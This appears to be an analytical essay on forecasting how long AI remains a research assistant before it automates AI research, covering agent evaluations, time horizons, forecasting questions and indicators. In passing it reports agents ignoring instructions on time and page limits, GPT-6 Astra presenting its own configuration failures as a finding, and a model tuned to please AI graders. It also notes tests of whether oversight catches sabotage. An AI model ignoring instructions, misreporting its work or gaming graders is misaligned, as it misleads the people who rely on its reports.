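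AI reviewers had warned the agents about many of the same problems. They recommended rejecting the second agent's paper in all ten rounds of review, and the agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. Members of the team write in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they spent more than a hundred hours studying the agents' logs. They found that both agents left more than half of their credits unspent and ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

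Ordinary training could probably fix some of these faults, such as leaving budget unused or exceeding a page limit. Failing to recognise that a small test proves very little looks harder to fix, because recognising this is much closer to the judgement that AI lacks, though the researchers disagree about whether the cause was poor judgement, poor logic or a lack of creativity.

Two papers are a very small sample. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail both attempts a quarter of the time. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Several leaders of the study had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself into superintelligence, which they acknowledge could have affected the design. The team repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, although that agent found a real dataset.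 Stronger models have come out since.

Agents that choose their own questions have a similar weakness. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) had two AI models review five papers by such agents. The reviewers gave average scores of 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5 for correctness, but 3.0 and 2.2 for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design, which limits what researchers can learn from the study even if the agent carries it out well.

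### What happens with everyday research work

Writing a publishable paper is hard, so tests on ordinary work are a useful comparison. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards Epoch uses for people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

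The missing 35% can make the rest useless. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. The models were good at suggesting research directions but worse at turning them into experiments.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead. These two leading models score about the same on Epoch AI's benchmark index, so the index doesn't capture a large difference in how well they do this work. If this round and the previous one are comparable, the score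 for Anthropic's best public model rose 17 points between reports published less than a month apart, which would be very fast progress.

OpenAI has data on much more real work, including November figures on how often agents complete different kinds of research task by themselves. Three of these figures come from OpenAI and two from a Russian report on the same data, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

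| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The lowest of these success rates is for a kind of coding, so the figures don't divide neatly into coding, which AI can do, and judgement, which it can't. Redwood Research's distinction may explain this, because code that serves a large model is expensive to test under real conditions, and it is hard to tell whether a training environment is good.

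The data also show little about how well agents would choose research priorities, because researchers rarely ask them to. OpenAI says people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. According to the Russian report, staff said people came up with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Researchers working on safety and the later stages of training credited people with all of them. But some working on initial training had developed ideas with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

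### Why time horizons look so different at work

METR's time horizons suggest much faster progress. At an 80% success rate, they grew from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. At a 50% success rate, Mythos Preview's time horizon was nearly the longest that METR's tasks can measure, so people now estimate newer models' time horizons from their benchmark scores. Todd estimates 30 to 40 hours for the best available models.

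Naam gets much shorter time horizons from the companies' internal data. At an 80% success rate, he estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes inside Google. Estimates from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts.

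Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would leave a three- or fourfold gap. That is close to Redwood Research's estimate in the spring that AI's time horizon on random tasks inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

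The slow growth depends heavily on the success rate. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table comes from fitting a standard S-shaped curve to the two figures for each month.

| Required success rate | Time horizon in March | Time horizon in October | Doubling time |
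|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | About 4 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | About 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 18 months |

The bottom row is a rough guide, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than any in those figures, but it comes close to Naam's result. Agents became much more likely to finish long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones. Researchers may also have started giving them harder tasks, in which case all three rows understate the improvement.

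Both sides can therefore find support in the same data. The 50% row is consistent with the fast growth that short forecasts assume. The 80% row helps explain why people still have to check so much of the work, and deciding whether a result is right is part of research judgement.

### Where AI already does very large tasks

AI can handle much longer tasks when the results are easy to check. In March 2026, Redwood Research estimated that agents had a 50% time horizon of a month to several years on software tasks that were easy to check and needed few new ideas. This was perhaps 20 times longer than their time horizon on METR's tasks.

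Redwood Research tried two such projects, each of which would have taken people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents completed the equivalent of 3 to 12 months of useful work after a person spent an hour or two writing guidance. They often set poor priorities and stopped too early, but could keep testing and improving the result.

They did much worse on an AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimised well. Their progress was worth between a few days and a little over a week of an expert's time. They struggled to find good ideas and to decide which ones deserved more effort, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. *Does AI speed up research?* similarly estimates about a week for agents improving leading algorithms in March 2026, and adds that running an agent twice doesn't produce two weeks' worth of progress. If agents can find only the easy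 improvements, running more of them will not make up for poor judgement.

Redwood Research nevertheless raised its probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. One reason is that much of the progress at AI companies comes from fairly unremarkable research. AI systems that are very fast engineers with mediocre judgement could speed up this research a great deal, working alone for months while people supply ideas and some of the judgement. AI would still be a research assistant in that case, though a very productive one.

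Judgement seemed to be improving much more slowly than general ability. Redwood Research suggests that outside areas where companies train AI intensively, judgement depends mainly on a model's initial training, which improves perhaps two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. At the pace of early 2026, AI seemed at least several years from matching top experts at getting the most out of expensive experiments. Redwood Research thought faster gains in initial training were possible in 2026, which would shorten that time.

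Anthropic's alignment experiments show the same strength on a smaller scale. In one project, the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, agents looked for better ways to train a strong model using guidance from a weaker one. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents outperformed a limited human baseline. In both this project and the company's tests on known alignment failures, agents invented and tested methods themselves, which takes some judgement, but people set the problem and the scoring.

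Anthropic has also tested judgement more directly. wenbo-io's *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes how the company took real sessions in which researchers had made a mistake. A model was given only what had happened before the mistake and proposed the next step. A second model, which was also given the outcome of the session, compared that proposal with the researcher's choice. This is a clever way to score open-ended decisions, and companies might be able to train on such scores. But the results are weak evidence about whether AI has better judgement overall, because the test includes only moments when the person chose badly. An AI that usually made worse decisions than researchers could still win many of these comparisons.

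### How much success in mathematics carries over

AI's results in mathematics are the best evidence that it can have important new ideas. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem is one example. Clark's *Import AI 480* reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture about quantum computing. thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra also scored 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

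To solve a famous problem, someone has to find a promising approach among many bad ones and know when to abandon an approach. AI's success on problems that human experts had failed to solve makes it hard to argue that it can only repeat familiar ideas. But mathematicians had already decided that these problems were important, and checking a proof takes far fewer resources than running a large AI experiment.

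An AI that can test many ideas can make up for a lot of poor judgement about which ones to try. Suppose each idea has a 1% chance of working. If the AI can test 300 separate ideas, it has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. If each test needs so many chips that the company can run only ten, the chance falls to less than 10%. To get back to 95% with ten tests, the AI would need ideas that each have about a 26% chance of working.

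Experiments can also give the wrong answer. If three of 300 ideas work and 5% of the useless ones look successful by chance, testing them all produces about 15 false successes alongside the three real ones. The AI then has to work out which to believe. A proof checker avoids this problem almost completely.

AI skill carries over unevenly even from mathematics to coding. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on a mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but 164 on the software engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. thezvi's review of GPT-6 Astra's successor, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing answers that AI graders score highly, but often misunderstands what the user wants. If companies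 use AI graders to train research judgement, they could end up with models that are better at getting high scores than at choosing experiments.

Like the compute bottleneck, how much carries over to AI research therefore depends largely on whether results from small models hold for large ones. If they do, AI can try thousands of ideas much as it does in mathematics. Otherwise, somebody has to choose the large experiments well.

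### Whether judgement is just another skill

Judgement may be one more skill that AI companies haven't yet trained well. The agents in the shadow evaluations started with good ideas, and their AI reviewers noticed many of the flaws that the experts did. If those reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, companies can use them to train agents to do better research. Kirgis and colleagues could not test whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

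Human judgement also has limits. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that a second round of review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. An AI might overtake people without especially good judgement, particularly if it can test far more ideas. One researcher at OpenAI still trusted their own sense of which ideas were worth pursuing but doubted that this advantage over AI would last.

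The other reading is that AI research will need human judgement for a long time. Feedback on important decisions will remain slow and expensive, and success on one problem may teach an AI little about the next. As AI takes over the tasks that are easy to check, more of the remaining work will be decisions that are hard to check. On this view, AI could keep solving famous mathematical problems for years while people choose the direction of AI research.

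The present evidence fits the second reading somewhat better for 2026 but is much less informative about 2028. Most of the clearest failures involve models that companies have already replaced, and Fable 5.2's apparent gain on Epoch AI's tasks would be hard to explain if judgement had stopped improving.

More shadow evaluations could help to settle the disagreement. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would have only about a one in a thousand chance of failing ten times in a row. If the best models of 2027 and 2028 failed ten out of ten new projects, despite serious efforts to train judgement and continued gains in mathematics and coding, that would be strong evidence against the view that judgement is just another skill. If they passed most of the projects, it would be hard to argue that people will remain necessary for long.

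AI companies could run a better test by giving an AI and a team of their best researchers the same chips and several months to improve the same model. Each side would choose its own experiments, and independent evaluators would compare the results at large scale using tests that neither side had seen. If the AI won repeatedly, that would show it no longer needed human judgement for this kind of work, even if experts still found its individual decisions strange. Repeated losses would be harder to interpret, because the AI might have had too few chips to benefit from its speed.

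## How forecasting questions can estimate the length

A contest between an AI and a team of top researchers would be the best evidence that the research-assistant period had ended, but nobody has held one. Until someone does, estimates of the period's length have to come from forecasters, whose answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

### Dates, gaps and conditions

The obvious approach is to ask when the period will start and when it will end, and then subtract. The result can be badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster considers these three cases equally likely:

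| Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2027 | 1 year |
| 2027 | 2035 | 8 years |
| 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |

The period lasts one year in two of the three cases, so its median length is one year. Subtracting the median start (2027) from the median end (2031) gives four years, which matches none of the cases. That start comes from the second row and that end from the third.

More detail about the dates wouldn't help. If the same starts and ends were paired from earliest to latest (2026 to 2027, 2027 to 2031 and 2030 to 2035), the lengths would be one, four and five years, with a median of four. A forecaster who forecast the start and end dates separately would give the same answers in both situations.

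Subtracting the average start date from the average end date does give the average length, which here is three years and four months. But a single far-off date can dominate an average, and someone who thinks AI may never reach a milestone can't give an average date for it.

A second approach is to ask directly how many months will separate two milestones. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports forecasts of this kind, with median takeoff speeds of about one year for Kokotajlo and two for Lifland. This kind of question makes the forecaster consider each possible start date together with the end date that would follow from it. But nobody can score the answer until both milestones have been reached.

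The third approach is to ask forecasters a conditional question, such as whether B will happen within 12 months of A if A happens by 2028. Asking the same about 24 and 36 months gives a rough distribution for the length. If A doesn't happen by 2028, the organisers cancel the questions.

The condition in a conditional question is itself evidence of how fast AI is progressing. If AI outdoes experts at month-long projects by 2027, progress has probably been fast, and B is likely to follow sooner than it would if A came in 2035. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because officials want to know how an investment or an agreement would change the outcome. A conditional forecast only partly answers that, since governments might agree to slow down only once AI had alarmed them. AI could then be advancing faster in the cases with an agreement than in those without one.

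### What forecasters have said so far

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked the experts to suppose that AI could already carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to estimate how likely it was to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years after that. The table gives the median answers from the four groups they invited.

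| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The overall answers fit a constant chance of about 5% a year, which would make the median gap roughly 14 years. Conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) supplied 42% of the replies and attracted people committed to building it, so the overall answers lean towards that group's views. The most-cited authors were more doubtful. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do.

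On the forecasting site Metaculus, casens (2021) asked in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* how much time would pass between "weak AGI" and the first superintelligent AI. Weak AGI here means a single system that passes a short list of tests, including a Turing test and learning an old Atari game, so it falls far short of a top researcher. The median forecast was 42 months when 283 people had taken part. By late October 2025, with 332 forecasters, the median was 32.8 months, with half of the probability between 9 months and 11 years. Earlier that year, Metaculus users gave a 12% chance that the gap would exceed 50 years.

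If the forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, those October figures imply about a 30% chance of superintelligence within one year of weak AGI and 44% within two. Müller and Bostrom's experts put the chance within two years at 10%, even though they started from a much more capable AI and so should have expected a shorter gap. The difference is probably both because opinion had changed a great deal by 2025 and because Metaculus attracts people with very different views.

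The estimate also depends on the end point. Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020) starts from the same event but ends with a superintelligent oracle, a system that only has to answer questions. Its median rose from 19 months to 22, still well below the median for superintelligent AI. Subtracting one Metaculus date forecast from another would add a further problem, because different groups of people answer each question. About 1,800 people had forecast the date of the first general AI system, more than five times as many as had forecast the gap.

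A 2025 pilot by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute addressed the research-assistant period more directly. Eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times faster before 2029. This meant that effective compute would have to grow as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018. A hypothetical panel of experts would compare models built with different methods by judging their economic value.

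| Assumption | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption brought the two groups much closer together, so a test of month-long projects would help settle their disagreement. Showing that AI beats people at day-long tasks would not help, because many participants already expected that by 2027. Assuming a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the pilot thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

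The superforecasters' figures also imply that they gave the assumption at most about a 44% chance of being true. They put the probability of the outcome at 8% overall and 18% if the assumption holds, and the overall probability must be at least the probability of the assumption times the probability of the outcome given the assumption. The limit is approximate because these figures are group medians, and it's possible that no single forecaster gave both.

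Even assuming that AI had surpassed researchers at month-long projects, both groups thought a threefold acceleration by 2029 was unlikely. Their answers modestly support a long period, but the sample was tiny, and the participants answered more than a year before METR found that Anthropic's pace had doubled.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger panel of computer scientists, people from the AI industry, other experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Institute says more than half of its 76 computer scientists are professors. In April and May 2026, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at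 no more than five times the cost of a person.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, their median date was 2050, with a 25% chance of arrival before 2039. Superforecasters gave a median date of 2047. The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived to about 2057.

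The panel's milestone is closer to TED-AI than to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), and it requires the system to be cheap and available to buy. A company could stop needing human researchers years before meeting it.

### What makes a question fail

The most common fault in forecasting questions is a vague end point, but even a precise definition doesn't make the answers stable. Sarma and colleagues report that changes in framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years under the same definition.

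Such answers can be far apart, as they were in the Institute's 2022 tournament of 169 forecasters. Rose Hadshar describes a question about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave a 21% chance that he would do so by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or something equally transformative. They may have expected Bostrom to use a looser definition, or they may not have noticed the conflict.

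A single named judge can settle a question quickly, but that person can die, lose interest or quietly change the standard. A panel avoids these problems, but forecasts of its verdict can be ambiguous. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what percentage of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of AI in 2030. A panelist should answer 25% for "rapid" if they are certain that a quarter of the panel will choose it, but also if they see a 25% chance that everyone will choose it and a 75% chance that nobody will. Critics pointed out that the Institute had reported such answers as if they were probabilities, and it corrected the wording, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

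Disputes over how questions resolve are also more common for AI than for other subjects. Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute guesses that fewer than 5% of questions on the betting site Polymarket end in dispute, but he thinks disputes are much more common for AI questions on Metaculus and its rival Manifold.

Even a clear question can be unanswerable if a company reaches the milestone with an unreleased model, because outsiders may not know. Limiting the question to products on sale avoids this problem, but the question then measures when a product that meets the milestone goes on sale, which may be later than when a company first reaches it.

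Finally, a pause can make a good forecast look bad. The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast for a SAR, for example, assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. To get an overall probability, a forecaster also has to estimate the chance of a slowdown and how it would change the chance of a SAR. Suppose a SAR has a 50% chance of arriving by a certain date without a pause and a 20% chance with one, and a pause is 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%. If the date passes without a SAR after a long pause, that doesn't count against the 50% forecast, which assumed no pause.

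### The dispute over Anthropic's prediction

Most of these faults appeared in a 2025 dispute over a prediction by Anthropic. In March, the company told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The term meant AI that matched or exceeded Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In an earlier essay, Amodei had described millions of copies of such an AI working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Ryan Greenblatt tried to make the prediction testable in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*.

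The first difficulty was that Anthropic hadn't given a probability. Its blog post said "we expect", which suggests more than 50%. The formal submission said such systems "could emerge" by then, and Amodei's essay added that they might take much longer. Greenblatt assumed the company meant about 50%, while his own estimate was 6%.

The prediction was also unclear about what AI would be able to do. Greenblatt took it to imply that AI could do virtually all AI research without people, at least as fast as people would have done it. He thought it also implied that AI could do nearly all remote scientific work at a typical laboratory and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He proposed calling the prediction false if AI plainly couldn't do these things by the start of July 2027. That deadline is generous for "early 2027", but the two sides could still argue about who was right if AI had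 automated AI research and not much else.

They might also disagree because they had seen different evidence. Greenblatt thought AI companies' employees could tell fairly easily whether AI had automated their own research. Outsiders might have to wait, especially if a company kept its best system internal. Automation of other fields would take longer to judge.

Greenblatt didn't want to wait until 2027 to learn anything, so he worked out what should happen earlier if the prediction was right. He took the sequence of events in *AI 2027*, compressed it to about 60% of its length and worked backwards from March 2027:

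| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not given here, since AI needs no engineers | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Virtually all AI research |
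| March 2027 | | "Powerful AI" as Anthropic described it |

He himself expected a speed-up of about 1.75 and AI that typically managed tasks of nearly a day by the end of 2026. He also wrote down in advance how he would revise his forecasts. If the June row came true, he would put the chance of fully automated AI research before May 2027 at 20% and move his median to about mid-2029. If 2026 went as he expected, he would move his forecasts slightly later.

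Recording near-term predictions is probably the most useful part of the exercise. Someone who expects AI to automate research in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2035 can both explain almost any single benchmark result, but that is harder if they have already predicted different numbers for next June.

### Three questions for the remaining time

The three questions below are meant to avoid these faults. The first concerns the end of the period, the second is conditional, and the third will have an answer soon enough to show which forecasters are forecasting well.

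1. *Will a leading AI company have a superhuman AI researcher by 31 December 2028?* Before the question opens, the organisers name five judges and two substitutes, none of whom works for an AI company or owns shares in one. The judges get confidential access to internal records and unreleased models. They answer yes if at least four of them agree that some company's research would go at least as well with its AI and no human researchers as with the world's best human researchers and no AI. What counts is the date when the company had the system, whether or not it released it. The judges report by 30 June 2029. If companies refuse the access needed for a decision, the organisers cancel the question, because a lack of evidence shouldn't count as a no.

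2. *If AI progress at a leading company runs at three times its earlier pace for six months, will that company have a superhuman AI researcher within the next 12 months?* The earlier pace is the company's average from March 2024 to October 2025 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An outside evaluator must confirm the acceleration before 2029. The organisers publish the list of benchmarks, the method of analysis and the rule for replacing saturated benchmarks when they open the question. The same judges decide about the researcher, and forecasters also give probabilities for 24 and 36 months.

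3. *In tests held during 2027, will AI agents write acceptable papers in at least five of ten open-ended research projects?* Researchers outside the AI companies choose ten questions from AI papers that nobody has published yet. Each agent gets six days and the same budget. Three reviewers grade its paper by the standards of a conference named in advance, and the papers they receive include some by people, without any indication of which are which. A paper passes if two reviewers accept it. The organisers use the most capable model they can get, released or not, and publish the results by 31 March 2028.

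For the first two questions, forecasters should estimate the overall probability, the probability assuming no pause, and the probability of a pause. A pause could mean at least 30 days in which a leading company stops training its most capable models, or halves the computing power for capabilities research, because of a law, an agreement or its own safety concerns. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were too short to count.

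These rules have drawbacks. The judges in the first question would have to make a hypothetical comparison, because no company will dismiss its researchers to settle a forecast. The second question may never apply, and three times is a somewhat arbitrary threshold. The organisers also have to fix the method in advance, because METR got very different factors for the same company when it used different reasonable methods. The third question has the clearest answer but is the least useful for estimating the length, since an AI could write good papers and still choose poor priorities for a whole company.

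Organisers could first test a question's wording on AI forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes systems that by July 2026 rivalled the best human forecasters. An AI can answer fifty versions of a question in an afternoon, and if small changes in wording move its answer by years, the question needs more work. The AI's forecasts would be less useful as an independent opinion, because it has probably read the same human forecasts as everyone else.

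### Updating while the period is under way

Since the period has already begun, forecasters now mainly need to estimate the time left. Many published forecasts give only a probability by a date, but there is a simple way to convert them. If P is the chance that the period ends within T years, and the risk of its ending stays constant, the yearly rate is

h = −ln(1 − P) / T

The expected time left is 1/h, and the median is about 0.69/h. The table applies this to forecasts for the next two years.

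| Chance that the period ends within two years | Chance in any one year | Median time left | Expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 13 years | 19 years |
| 30% | 16% | 3.9 years | 5.6 years |
| 50% | 29% | 2 years | 2.9 years |
| 70% | 45% | 14 months | 20 months |
| 90% | 68% | 7 months | 10 months |

Erdil's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years converts to a median time of 9 to 20 years. Low probabilities are the hardest to convert because going from 10% to 20% roughly halves the expected time, and forecasters can rarely say why they chose one over the other.

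A constant rate also means that forecasters learn nothing from the passing of time, which is unrealistic. Suppose someone considers two possibilities equally likely. In the fast one, the period has a 70% chance of ending each year, and in the slow one it has a 5% chance. The chance that it ends in the first year is 37.5%. If the year passes and companies still need human researchers, the probability of the fast possibility falls to

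(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 24%

The chance that the period ends the following year is then about 21%, and the expected time left rises from about 10 years to about 15. So for someone who is unsure about the speed, an uneventful year is evidence that the end is further away than it seemed. A year in which companies paused for six months should count as only half a year.

Other evidence can cancel this out. If researchers saw a result three times as likely under the fast possibility as under the slow one, the probability of the fast possibility would rise from 24% back to about 49%. The size of the update depends on how much more likely the result was under one possibility than the other, so a high score on a benchmark that everyone expected AI to master should hardly change the estimate.

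### Early indicators

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Ten of them bear fairly directly on how much of the period is left:

| Indicator | Less time left if | More time left if |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of research skills | AI gets better at choosing ideas and interpreting results | Gains are mostly in coding |
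| AI alone compared with people using AI | AI alone does as well | People still improve the results |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score | It falls faster each year | It falls at the old rate |
| Staff surveys | AI helps more with planning and choosing research | AI helps more only with set tasks |
| High-stakes decisions | AI settles research priorities and plans training runs | People decide with little help |
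| Researchers' use of time | They spend less time directing and checking AI | Checking takes up the time that AI saves |
| Number of researchers | It falls while progress speeds up | Companies keep hiring to go faster |
| Use of computing power | A growing share runs AI researchers | The share stays level |
| Computing's share of research spending | It rises faster than chip prices and experiments explain | It stays level |
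| Permissions | AI may start major work without approval | People must approve each important step |

The other four questions concern safety: whether oversight systems catch sabotage in tests, how models behave in tests for misalignment, how many defects AI's work contains, and how often AI tries to subvert real research. Bad results might lengthen the period, since companies would have a reason to keep people in charge of work that AI could otherwise do alone.

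Most of the indicators have other possible explanations. A company might employ fewer researchers because it is short of money, or hire more because AI has made each one more valuable. The permissions a company gives its AI reflect how much it trusts the AI, which may differ from what the AI can do. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend reading the metrics together.

The most informative comparison is probably between AI alone and people using AI. If people add nothing to the results across a wide range of research, including the choice of problems, the period is nearly over. This comparison is also one of the more expensive ones, because experts have to do long tasks under controlled conditions.

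A cheaper design could build on a pilot that METR published on 30 November 2026. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them all up to eight hours to make the same training script run faster. Everyone had some AI help, which avoids the problem of developers refusing to work without it. Adding a group in which the AI worked alone would show how much the people contributed. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether their contribution was shrinking, at least on easily measured tasks like this one.

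METR asked technical workers how much more value AI helped them produce in March 2026 and how much more they expected it to help them produce in March 2027. The survey is worth repeating next spring because the new answers would show whether people can predict their own uplift even a year ahead.

Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for reconsidering long forecasts, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks by itself, or AI "substantially" automating more than half of AI research. Both triggers need sharper definitions. AI can already do some very large software projects when the results are easy to check. Anthropic's August figures would meet the second trigger if "substantially" means large portions of a task, but not if it means most of it.

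Outsiders can't yet follow most of these indicators. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that the existing evidence is insufficient for forecasting automated AI research and depends on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. Totals would protect companies' secrets but could hide that one company is far ahead of the others, which is the case that matters most for the end of the period.

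### How earlier forecasts did

Forecasters have usually underestimated progress on well-defined tests. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The jump was less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the earlier leading models had solved three between them.

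The same thing happened in the spring. The panel's median expert expected the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR measured just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed in May.

People who follow AI closely made similar mistakes. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. A mid-year check, *Hurtling through 2026*, found mathematics clearly ahead of the predictions and logistics and video roughly on track. The prediction that AI would write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch had become hard to judge, because AI had proved results worth publishing but had not clearly written the papers unaided.

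Forecasts of AI's usefulness to researchers have erred in both directions. *AI 2027* overestimated uplift in early 2025, as the AI Futures Project later acknowledged, partly because METR had not yet published its trial in which developers worked more slowly with AI. By November 2026, the same team had underestimated how much AI would speed up progress.

Greenblatt's forecast for 2026 had mixed results too. The table compares it with the timeline he built for Anthropic's prediction and with the evidence from the second half of the year.

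| Measure | Greenblatt's forecast for the end of 2026 | Timeline leading to powerful AI in March 2027 | Evidence from July to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up from AI | 1.75 times for engineers | About 5 times in September | About 2.5 times in Kwa's estimate for Anthropic; 12 times in its staff polls |
| Tasks that AI completes half the time inside a company | Nearly a day | Many months in September | About 2.2 hours at OpenAI |

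AI was more useful than Greenblatt expected but much less useful than the fast timeline predicted, according to Kwa's estimate. According to the staff polls, it was more useful than either forecast. Both forecasts of task length were too high, the fast one by a factor of hundreds. The figures cover different companies and slightly different kinds of work, which may explain part of the conflict.

The measures already disagreed early in the year. According to a post that Wunan quoted, the uplift reported by Anthropic's heaviest users, taken at face value, put progress ahead of even the most aggressive scenarios.

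Greenblatt also relied on METR's long-run trend, which pointed to a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 3 hours by the end of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview reached both by May. His timeline for Anthropic's prediction had AI usually completing huge, easily checked software projects from scratch by October or November. By the spring, AI had already made partial progress toward this in Redwood Research's trials, and he moved his forecasts earlier.

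Overall, forecasters were too cautious about tasks with clear answers and much less consistent about ordinary research work, where they also disagree about what has already happened. This gives reason to expect AI to master the next benchmarks earlier than forecast, but it doesn't show that research judgement will also arrive early. Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts by which to judge accuracy. None of the forecasts above concerned the length of the period itself. A good record on short-term questions may not help much either, since Sempere (2023) warns in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term ones. The next clear test comes at the start of July 2027, when Greenblatt's deadline for Anthropic's prediction passes.
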